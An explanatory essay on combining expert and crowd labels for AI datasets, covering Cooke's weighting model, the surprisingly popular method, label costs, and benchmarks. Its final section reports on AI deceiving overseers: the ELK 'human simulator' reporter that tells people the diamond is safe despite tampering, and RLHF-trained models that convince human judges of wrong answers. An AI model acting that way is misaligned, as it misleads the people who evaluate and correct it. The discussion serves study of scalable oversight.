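Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts and weights them by their results. Analysts have used it for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where nobody can observe the quantity of interest in time. Along with the questions of interest, each expert gets usually about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts already know or will learn later. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how the experts' answers to the test questions become weights.

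The experts don't give single answers. For each quantity they typically give a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The model then scores them on calibration, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, by asking how surprising the outcomes would be if the ranges were as reliable as the expert says. Suppose that two of ten true values fall outside an expert's ranges. With honest 90% ranges, at least two would do so about 26% of the time, so this is no cause for concern. If seven fall outside, the corresponding chance is about 1 in 110,000. (The actual score also uses the middle values.)

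The other score measures informativeness, so a range of 5 to 20 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients scores higher than a range of 0 to 500. The model multiplies the two scores to get a weight and gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold. It then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights.

In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) looked at 516 experts in 49 studies conducted since 2006, and only 133 passed a conventional statistical test of whether their stated uncertainty matched the outcomes. The differences between experts reflected more than luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel, which should change little if nobody is consistently better than anyone else. By chance, about two or three of the real panels should have had average scores in the top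 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

Researchers have disputed for years whether Cooke's weights beat a plain average. The weights scored higher in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the model's own scoring formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Robert Clemen instead removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Cooke's weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Later tests of this kind, by Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

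Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the panel gives a probability of only 32% to tails, the result it has to predict. The objection is sound when one result can change the weights this much, but we can't tell from it how large the bias was in the real studies.

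Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of the test questions and scored them on the other 20%, using every possible split. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 studies in the larger set. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 42 of 49 would happen less than once in a million times.

That is strong evidence that the weights do better on Cooke's combined score, but weaker evidence that they are better for every purpose. On the questions held back for testing, the weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an average statistical accuracy of 0.43 against 0.54. They scored higher overall because they were much more informative, so someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might still choose equal weights. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice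 sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the individual weights of seven experts ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which questions were used to set them.

Cooke is also an author of both large comparisons. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) provides an outside check. It proposes a rival method and scores it on the 45 early studies with a different formula. The rival method was almost certainly better than equal weights (a probability of 0.999), but the probability that it was better than Cooke's model was only 0.66. This result indirectly supports Cooke's model and comes from people with no reason to favour him.

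In labelling, a builder can check the final answers too, as Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, did with language models on multiple-choice exams. They set the weights in each subject from a fifth of the questions, using a simpler score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, and tested them on the rest. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

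| Panel and exam | Majority vote | Equal average | Cooke-style weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 87.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 93.5 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

Weighting the models made little difference when they were about equally good. When their skill varied, weighting scored two to four points higher than treating them equally, mostly by keeping the weaker models from lowering the score. On MMLU-Pro, the harder exam, the best model alone did as well as the weighted combination of all seven.

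Dataset builders can get steadier weights than Cooke's analysts because they can test each rater on more items. A rater can label a hundred test items in the time an expert might take to make ten careful estimates. As in hiring tests, though, the known answers should be outcome labels, not a senior physician's opinions.

### Finding a minority that knows better

Sometimes only a few raters know the answer and no test items are available. For these cases, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

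When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both sides are about equally sure. But their predictions of how others will vote differ. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. If 60% say yes and predict on average that 85% will do so, while the other 40% predict that 70% will, the average prediction is 79%. Since only 60% said yes, "no" got more votes than predicted, so the method picks "no".

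To see why this method should work, imagine one world in which Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes, and another in which it isn't and 60% do. "Yes" wins the vote in both worlds. People who aren't sure which world they live in will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual vote will be either 60% or 90%, so whether it falls below or above their predictions shows which world is real. Prelec and colleagues prove that with enough ideal respondents, the method always selects the best answer given the respondents' evidence.

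The method was tested on state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and prices of artworks. Across 490 items, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. That total counts the same 50 state capitals three times and the same 90 artworks twice, with different respondents each time. The reduction was 48% on the state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On the 290 items where people also gave their confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than a rule that picks the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference could be due to chance.

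The artworks show how a majority can be less accurate than its members. Expensive works are rare, so anyone who is unsure sensibly guesses low. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect chose a high price when about 25% of the votes supported it, because people had expected even fewer votes for a high price.

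The method needs people who know something that others don't, and who realise that others don't know it. It is meant to find raters like a cardiologist in 1986 who had seen the early safety data on flecainide and expected most colleagues to approve the drug anyway. If nobody has the relevant evidence, or if the evidence is misleading, the method will fail, as will every other method. It also gains little when respondents have no idea how others will answer. In the general knowledge study, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, which left little room to overturn the majority.

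Comparing raters' votes with their predictions of how others will vote would be expensive for most labelling projects, because it takes more than two or three raters per item. Raters can also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters according to a formula that rewards honest answers and predictions. The method may be most useful for a small number of important items on which a builder suspects that the majority is wrong.

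### Equal weights, measured weights or a single expert

These methods need different things from the builder, and few of them add any information that the raters didn't already have:

| Method | What it needs | Information from outside the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | Raters who are usually right on each kind of item | None |
| Dawid–Skene | Many items, several raters on each, and mostly independent errors | None |
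| Surprisingly popular answer | Many raters per item, who also predict one another's answers | None, though it learns more from each rater |
| Cooke's model, or log-odds weights from a test | Test items that resemble the real ones | The known answers |
| One expert's label | Good evidence that the expert outweighs everyone else | Only if that evidence comes from outcomes |

Equal weights are a sensible default when raters have similar training and the builder can't test them, and they lose little accuracy when skills are close. Shapley and Grofman show that a simple majority is the best rule for three independent raters who are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time. That majority is right about 72% of the time. If the 65% rater were right only 55% of the time, the majority's accuracy would fall to 67%, and the builder would do better to follow the 70% rater alone.

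Measured weights are worth using when raters differ a lot and the builder has enough known answers to show it. Perhaps 100 test items for each kind of judgement would be a reasonable start, with safe and unsafe answers scored separately. If the test shows little difference between raters, equal weights are better than weights based on small chance differences in the scores. When known answers are scarce, a builder can use them to check Dawid–Skene's estimates. A rater who agrees with everyone else but fails the known items probably shares their mistakes.

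Under the philosophical idea of pre-emption, people should follow one expert whatever the others say. Statistically, this is the best policy for independent raters when the expert's weight is greater than all the others' combined. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that, under some assumptions about how skill varies, following the best member's opinion is far more likely than a majority vote to be the optimal rule, especially in large panels. This finding compares how often each rule is optimal, not how much accuracy a builder loses by choosing the other one. It also doesn't help a builder who has misidentified the best member.

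The case for trusting the expert is stronger when crowd raters tend to make the same mistakes. If 27 independent raters with 60% accuracy all disagreed with an expert with 90% accuracy, the odds would be thousands to one that the expert was wrong. But if the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the whole crowd counts about as much as one such expert, and the two answers are about equally likely. The builder should then look for new evidence about the item, such as a published trial or a test result, instead of collecting another crowd vote.

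## What expert labels cost and where to spend them

A large enough crowd can match an expert if its members are usually right and their errors are independent. A builder choosing between them also has to consider price. Expert time was expensive in late 2026, and the best-known place to hire a crowd had just closed.

### The market in late 2026

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, specialists in condensed matter physics $170, and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The average rate that month at Mercor, a platform that recruits professionals for AI developers, was $110 an hour, according to EconoTimes's *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026).

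Platforms offer very different rates for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the adverts the board tracks. On 4 December 2026, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24. The category is broad, so part of the gap may come from different jobs. But medians for medicine and nursing alone ran from $37 to $180, and those for law from $20 to $141, partly because platforms hire in different countries. The adverts don't show whether the $300 raters label more accurately than the $24 ones, so a builder would have to test both.

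Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its page *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). For 21 years it had been the standard source of cheap crowd labels, including those in Snow and colleagues' comparison with experts. Workers typically earned a few cents per task. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, though The Next Web notes in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) that this count isn't recent. Amazon gave no reason for the closure beyond an "assessment". One long-time worker said the site had been in decline for years and many people had moved to its competitors.

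Builders can still hire crowds elsewhere, such as on Prolific, a British platform for data work where 70% of participants are not experts. But much of what researchers know about crowds comes from Mechanical Turk. The finding that about four crowd raters match one expert on headlines is based on its workers in 2008, so a builder who relies on it should check it again on the new platform.

### Advertised pay and earned pay

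An advert shows what a platform offers for an hour's work, not how many hours a rater will get. The careers site Built In reports that Mercor pays $1.5 million a day to roughly 30,000 contractors. That averages $50 a day each, or $350 a week, which is a little over three hours' work at $110. (This is rough, because the two figures may come from different months and some contractors may want only a few hours.)

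Labelling work can also stop without warning. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of this work, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. She saw an advert for copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and applied to Mercor a few weeks later when invited. Mercor paused her first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Futurism's *Short Changed* describes a larger case, in which Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed some 5,000 labellers at its peak. The base rate was $21 an hour, and Mercor offered them very similar work at $16.

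Many raters earn far less than the adverts for specialists suggest. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones lower a $15 wage to about $13.60 an hour. The union has an interest in the subject and the sample is small, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole industry. They also mostly cover a different workforce from the lawyers and physicians in the adverts.

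### Why difficult items cost more

The price of a label depends on the hourly rate, the time it takes and the number of people who check it, all of which tend to rise with difficulty. Suppose a crowd rater earns $15 an hour and takes four minutes to label an answer, so the label costs $1. A physician at $150 an hour needs 20 minutes to read the patient's history and check a dose against a guideline, which costs $50. Because physicians often disagree, the builder hires two, and the label costs $100. The hourly rate is ten times as high, the check takes five times as long and it needs twice as many people, so the label costs a hundred times as much. If the two physicians disagree as often as those on HealthBench did, and a third settles each dispute, the average cost per label rises by another $11.

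Hourly rates rise with expertise because fewer people can do the work. Almost anyone who reads German can sort German restaurant reviews by topic, but very few people can check a question about the tendons in a hummingbird's tail. These experts usually have other jobs, so a recruiter has to offer enough to compete.

Writing test material takes even longer. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. Each task took several hours, and someone else then reviewed it. The $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam comes to $200 per published question, not counting the cost of checking answers.

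Testing the raters is another expense. If an applicant labels 100 items with known outcomes at $50 each, the test costs $5,000. If half the applicants pass, the builder spends $10,000 on testing for each rater hired. That adds $10 to each label if the rater later labels 1,000 items, but $100 if the rater labels only 100. Testing a few experts and keeping them is therefore cheaper than hiring a new group for every project.

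### How a few expert labels correct many cheap ones

A builder often wants an average, such as the share of a model's answers that physicians would call safe. Cheap labels can make that estimate more precise even if they are biased. Let X be the crowd's label for an answer and Y the expert's, with 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe". The builder collects crowd labels for all N answers and expert labels for a random n of them. The estimate is

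(average Y on the n answers) + *b* × (average X on all N answers − average X on the n answers)

where *b* measures how much the expert's label tends to rise with the crowd's. The part in brackets corrects for luck in the draw. If the crowd thinks the n answers are safer than the rest, the sample probably contains too many safe ones.

For example, the crowd calls 90% of all 5,000 answers safe, but 91% of the 264 that experts also labelled. Experts call 80% of those 264 safe. If the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.6, *b* is about 0.84, and the estimate is 80 − 0.84 × (91 − 90), or about 79.2%. The crowd is far too lenient, but its leniency raises both of its averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out.

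To see how precise this is, split each expert label into a part that the crowd's label predicts and a remainder:

Y = *a* + *b*X + *e*

If the correlation is *r* and the expert labels have variance *s*², the predicted part has variance *r*²*s*² and the remainder, *e*, has variance (1 − *r*²)*s*². Putting this into the estimate leaves

*a* + *b* × (average X on all N answers) + (average *e* on the n answers)

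The predicted part is now an average over N answers, while only the remainder depends on the small sample. The two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance = (1 − *r*²)*s*²/n + *r*²*s*²/N

(This ignores the small error from having to estimate *b*. N includes the answers that experts also labelled.)

With 400 expert labels and no crowd, the variance is *s*²/400, or 0.0025*s*². With *r* = 0.6, 264 expert labels and 5,000 crowd labels give 0.64/264 + 0.36/5,000, which is also about 0.0025. At $100 and $1 per label, the combination costs $31,400 instead of $40,000. The saving depends heavily on the correlation:

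| Correlation between crowd and experts | Expert labels needed with 5,000 crowd labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd labels | 400 | $40,000 |
| 0.3 | 367 | $41,700 |
| 0.6 | 264 | $31,400 |
| 0.8 | 152 | $20,200 |
| 0.9 | 82 | $13,200 |

At a correlation of 0.3, crowd labels cost more than they save. Even at 0.6, the builder doesn't need 5,000 of them, because about 2,085 crowd labels and 275 expert labels would give the same precision for $29,600. Reaching 0.6 may also take several people per label, as it did on Snow and colleagues' headlines, where it took about four. The $1 per crowd label would then have to cover all of those people.

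*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general method, which combines a small set of real measurements with a machine-learning system's predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the system works, including for quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients. Labels from a crowd or a language model can replace the predictions.

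*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this method to comparing machine translation systems. Y is the difference between the human scores for two systems' translations of the same text, and X is the difference between their scores from an automatic metric. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about *r*², or 36% at a correlation of 0.6. A negative correlation of the same strength saves just as many, because *b* becomes negative. With the best value of *b*, the combined estimate never has a higher variance than one from human scores alone, but the builder has to estimate *b*, and a very small sample can give a poor estimate.

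A builder who wants only an average can also save money by giving each answer to one expert instead of two. With the variances from HealthBench, 400 physician labels would give a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points if spread over 400 cases, and about 2.5 if each of 200 cases got two labels. A second reviewer may be worth the money for an answer key, where each label has to be right. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes a public simulator for testing such choices with 100 to 50,000 items and one to 500 raters per item.

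### Maven, a model for combining the two sources

Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) describe Maven in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*. Maven is a hierarchical Bayesian model for yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a post breaks a rule. It starts from rough assumptions about how the labels arise and revises them as data comes in. Dawid–Skene estimates raters' reliability from their agreement alone, whereas Maven can compare the crowd's labels with some expert labels.

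Maven also uses the scores of the AI model under test, which might give one post a 95% chance of breaking the rule and another 40%. It uses only the scores' ranking of the posts, so it still works if the model is badly overconfident. Maven estimates the missing expert labels from this ranking and the available labels. The builder can then calculate many measures of performance, including how many of the violations the model catches.

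In tests on simulated and real data, Maven's estimates were less biased than those from crowd labels alone and varied less than those from expert labels alone. Meta uses Maven to measure models in production. An earlier abstract of the paper reports that for one of these models, Maven gave an estimate indistinguishable from the experts' own, with the same variance, and cut labelling costs by 42%. By the *r*² rule, a saving of that size would require a correlation of at least 0.65. But this result comes from one model at one company, and savings may be smaller on other tasks. Maven also relies on its assumptions about the raters being at least roughly correct, whereas prediction-powered inference needs little more than a random sample.

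### Sending physicians only the disputed items

It makes sense to send experts the items whose labels are most likely to be wrong, since a builder can't tell from a better average which labels to fix. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* with MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to calculate the score.

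Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate the 1,047 test labels without access to the originals. The copies could look up scoring rules, run code, and answer "N/A" if a note lacked the necessary information. When at least four agreed, or three agreed and another came close, their answer became the new label. Of the 887 new labels this produced, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were "N/A", so 286 original labels, or 27% of the test, did not match the recalculation.

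Some of the original mistakes were easy to recognise. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one note and extracted a value no living patient could have. One script counted part of a coma score twice. Another item required a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but this patient's blood sugar was low.

Three physicians then calculated the scores for 50 of the most disputed items, one physician per item, usually without seeing either label. The physician's score matched the new label on 37 items and the original label on 10. Ye and colleagues used the physicians' scores as the final labels for those 50 items. If a score exposed a systematic mistake in the recalculation, they also corrected other items of the same type, so one review could fix several labels.

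Correcting the labels raised the scores of four leading models on the 887 items by 16 to 23 points, from between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that differed only in which labels they received as feedback. On the 50 items that physicians had labelled, the copy trained on the new labels got 51.9% and the copy trained on the original labels got 38.4%. The two sets of labels differed most on those items, so a builder should expect a smaller gap elsewhere. The gap was 8.7 points on the full 887 items, most of which Gemini alone had relabelled, and about one point on three other medical tests.

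The study is good evidence that many of the original labels were wrong, but the figure of 27% comes mainly from Gemini's calculations. The original label did not match the physician's on 80% of the reviewed items. If that held for all 286 disputes, about 22% of the test would have wrong labels. The share of wrong labels may well be lower among the milder disputes, though the 160 items without a new label may also contain errors. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that physicians make mistakes too, and that five copies of one model can all misread a scoring rule the same way.

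Targeted review also misses mistakes that both sets of labels share. If 50 of 1,000 items are disputed, the original label might be wrong on 30 of those and on about 28 of the other 950. An expert would then find 30 errors by reviewing the disputed items, compared with about three by reviewing 50 random items. But nearly half the errors would remain undetected after the targeted review. The builder could therefore have the expert review a random 95 of the undisputed items as well. If three are wrong, the builder can estimate that the undisputed items contain roughly 30 errors, since the sample covers a tenth of them.

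### What economising can hide

All these methods estimate what the experts would have said, so they reproduce the experts' errors. In 1986, someone building a dataset could have combined a few hundred labels from cardiologists with thousands from a crowd to estimate very precisely how often cardiologists approved of flecainide, but that estimate would not have shown whether the drug helped patients.

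Buying more labels doesn't correct a mistake that the experts share. Suppose experts call 80% of a sample of 400 answers safe, which gives a standard error of two percentage points. If they all make the same mistake on a quarter of the answers they call unsafe, their figure is five points off. Quadrupling the budget to $160,000 would cut the standard error to one point, but the figure would still be five points off.

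At that stage, money is better spent on outcomes. The same formula works if Y is an outcome label and X is an expert's opinion. A builder who wants to know how often research proposals succeed could ask experts to rate thousands of them and pay to have a random sample carried out. The amount saved by using the experts' ratings would again depend on their correlation with the outcomes, which may be low for research proposals.

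Rushing experts makes their labels worse. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers with a target time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Fatigue can have a similar effect. Katya's second project began with an introductory call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid the tasks would disappear again.

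Suppose 20% of a model's answers are dangerous. Physicians with enough time miss a tenth of the dangerous answers and report a rate of 18%. Hurried physicians miss three-tenths and report 14%. If hurrying halves the time per answer, the builder gets 800 labels for the price of 400, and the margin of error shrinks from about 3.8 points to 2.4. But the hurried estimate is 6 points below the true rate, while the slower one is 2 points below.

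Low pay can also drive away experienced raters, the ones a builder most wants to keep. Nahum and colleagues found that crowd workers who had completed more items produced better labels. If a platform cuts pay, as Mercor did when it moved people from $21 to $16, some experienced raters may leave, and their replacements will have to learn the rules.

Raters may also pass off a language model's answers as their own. The Next Web cites a 2023 study from Switzerland in which as many as 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used AI to do their tasks. The share probably varies with the task, since a chatbot saves more time on writing a summary than on ticking a box.

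If only the crowd copies labels from a model, the combined estimate is still sound because the experts' labels correct it, though the builder has paid people for labels a model could have supplied more cheaply. If the experts do it, the correction fails, and the statistics may look better than before. Suppose honest experts would call 20% of answers dangerous, a model calls 10% dangerous, and the two sets of labels have a correlation of 0.6. The builder uses the model for the cheap labels, and the experts secretly copy half of theirs from the same model. The share of answers the experts label dangerous falls to 15%, and the correlation rises to about 0.76. By the formula, 180 expert labels are then enough, compared with 264 if the experts had been honest, so the builder buys fewer expert labels even though they are less trustworthy.

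A very high correlation between experts and a model is therefore worth investigating before anyone cuts the number of experts. The best check is to include some items the model is known to get wrong and see whether the experts repeat its mistakes. Mercor requires contractors to install monitoring software, but that won't catch someone who consults a chatbot on their phone. Experts may have good reasons to use a model, such as finding a guideline, and a builder can allow this as long as the experts record their own labels first.

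## Labelling the work of systems that outperform their raters

An expert who secretly copies labels from a less accurate model spoils a test. On some tasks in late 2026, however, the model is more accurate than even a careful, honest expert, so when its answer differs from the expert's label, the expert is more likely to be wrong.

### How far a weaker reference lowers the score

Suppose physicians' yes-or-no labels are right 87% of the time, the figure that the agreement rate on HealthBench implied under some strong assumptions. Let *a* be the accuracy of the labels and *s* the accuracy of the system. If their errors are independent, the system matches a label when both are right or both are wrong:

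score = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *a*)

| System | True accuracy | Score against the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the physicians | 87% | 77% |
| Better than the physicians | 95% | 83% |
| Perfect | 100% | 87% |
| Reproduces the physicians' verdicts | 87% | 100% |

The copy scores 13 points higher than the perfect system. The labels also shrink the differences between systems that don't copy, since improving from 87% to 100% accuracy raises the score by less than 10 points.

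*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula, for human graders who may be lenient or strict. If they accept a share *h* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

score = *h* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

Lenient graders who accept 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would give a system with 60% accuracy a score of 69%, and a perfect system 95%. So the same graders can flatter a weak system and hold back a strong one. A builder who knows *h* and *f* can work backwards to the true accuracy:

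*s* = (score − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

With the physicians (*h* = 0.87, *f* = 0.13), a score of 77.4% converts back to an accuracy of 87%, but a score of 93% converts to an impossible 108%. Either the physicians are better than the builder thought, or the system shares their mistakes. If it shares them, its accuracy could be from 80%, if every label it disagrees with is right, to 94%, if every one is wrong.

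Weak reference labels can even reverse the ranking of two systems. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a judging system called JEV with GPT-6 on 240 items from HaluEval, a test of whether an answer contains invented claims. Against the supplied labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7%. After people replaced 28 labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%. Those percentages imply that all 28 corrections favoured GPT-6, so the result depends heavily on how the audit chose which labels to check, and the paper lists that selection among its limitations.

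Human checks reported in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) suggest that about 36% of the labels in a hard image-recognition benchmark are wrong, so a perfect model would score about 64%. Estimates based on model judges ranged from 37% to 58%.

A system far below the ceiling loses little, as on HLE when it was new. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting whether a caller speaking Tamil has finished talking, puts the accuracy of its labels at about 97.1%. Its best model scores 86.1%, so better labels would hardly change the picture. (The 97.1% comes from 197 clips that one listener judged, and three of that listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong.)

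### What training on such labels rewards

Developers also train systems on these labels, and the kind of mistake affects what a system learns. Say a physician gets 13 labels wrong out of 100. Eight follow a pattern, such as approving standard doses for patients with weak kidneys, and five are slips from tiredness. A model can learn the pattern but not the slips, because nothing in the items predicts them. At most, it could memorise the slips if it were trained on the same items again.

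A model that always gives the correct answer will match 87 of the labels. A model that reproduces the physician's pattern of errors and is otherwise correct will match 95, though only 92 of its answers will be correct. Training therefore rewards the second model for predicting the physician's label instead of giving the correct answer.

If a physician made only slips, a model trained on the physician's labels could become more accurate than the physician. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, and GPT-4 performed much better than the weaker model on language tasks. A system can therefore outperform its raters, but its builder can't tell from the labels alone which of the raters' mistakes it has learned.

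Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a harder version of the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and the developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training labels by watching the video. Two quite different reporters could do well:

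- The *direct translator* works out what the system itself has inferred about the diamond, and puts that into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers in simple cases. They differ when a thief tampers with the camera too skilfully for anyone to notice. The prediction part must represent the tampering somehow, since it predicts the fake picture correctly. The translator's answer will be that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's will be that it is still there.

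The simulator scores higher when the labels contain a mistake of this sort, because it copies the mistake. Without such mistakes, the two reporters score the same, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. Christiano and colleagues mostly worry about this second case. When experts label the work of a system that has overtaken them, their mistakes are the more immediate problem. If a system in 1986 had somehow inferred from patients' records that flecainide was killing people, and its developers had trained it on cardiologists' labels, reporting the deaths as the drug's effect would have lowered its score.

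One proposed solution in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or depend more on the system's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator has little use for that state. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state to choose randomly among stories that would fit the video. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more honest. These are worst-case arguments, so they don't show that any existing system behaves this way.

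*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human preferences. Wen and colleagues had people with limited time judge answers that models gave to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems before and after this training. After training, the models convinced people more often but were not right more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18.3 on programming.

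In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code behind those numbers and traced much of the result to bugs that had made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they fixed one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The mechanism is still plausible, because training on what people accept rewards whatever makes them accept it, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is uncertain.

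### Diagnosis and research: two different results

Microsoft's study of diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, is probably the clearest comparison of a system with experts on cases with an independent answer key. The system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of physicians, one of whom looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. It diagnosed 83.2% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly. *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that generalist physicians scored 36.1% with reference materials and roughly 22% without. On emergency department admissions, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

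An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the procedure. The physician or the system starts with a few sentences about the patient and has to ask questions and order tests. A second model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the second model invents a plausible result. The answer key is the diagnosis that the journal published. A third model scores each answer against it on a five-point rubric that physicians wrote, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

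Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap. Physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses, half of them the system's, and disagreed with the model's pass-or-fail verdict on only five. In four of those they thought the model had been too strict.

The comparison is also limited because the patients were simulated, and Yildirim quotes the researchers as expecting a smaller gap against specialists. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a separate study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from a Boston emergency department, which are a more ordinary test.

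Had the generalists' own diagnoses been the key for the hard cases, the result would have been unrecognisable. A system that is right on 83% of cases and physicians who are right on 36% must both be right on somewhere between 19% and 36% of them. MAI-DxO would therefore have scored at most 36%, plus any cases where it made the same mistake as a physician. (Judging someone else's diagnosis is easier than finding one, so physicians would do better as graders than these numbers suggest.)

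Research is an exception, at least for the models tested in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and credits for running experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

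The agents handled all the engineering. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible, but the agents dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, failed, and then argued that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself. But anyone can see many of the faults, such as a general conclusion drawn from a handful of trials, or a paper that runs past the page limit. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults. Two papers are weak evidence about research in general, and stronger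 models have come out since, but these experts could still see what was wrong with the work and explain it.

Models could not have taken over the grading either. The agents' automatic reviewers raised many of the same objections as the authors, but buried the serious ones among minor ones. They rejected every draft, but both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted a good one.

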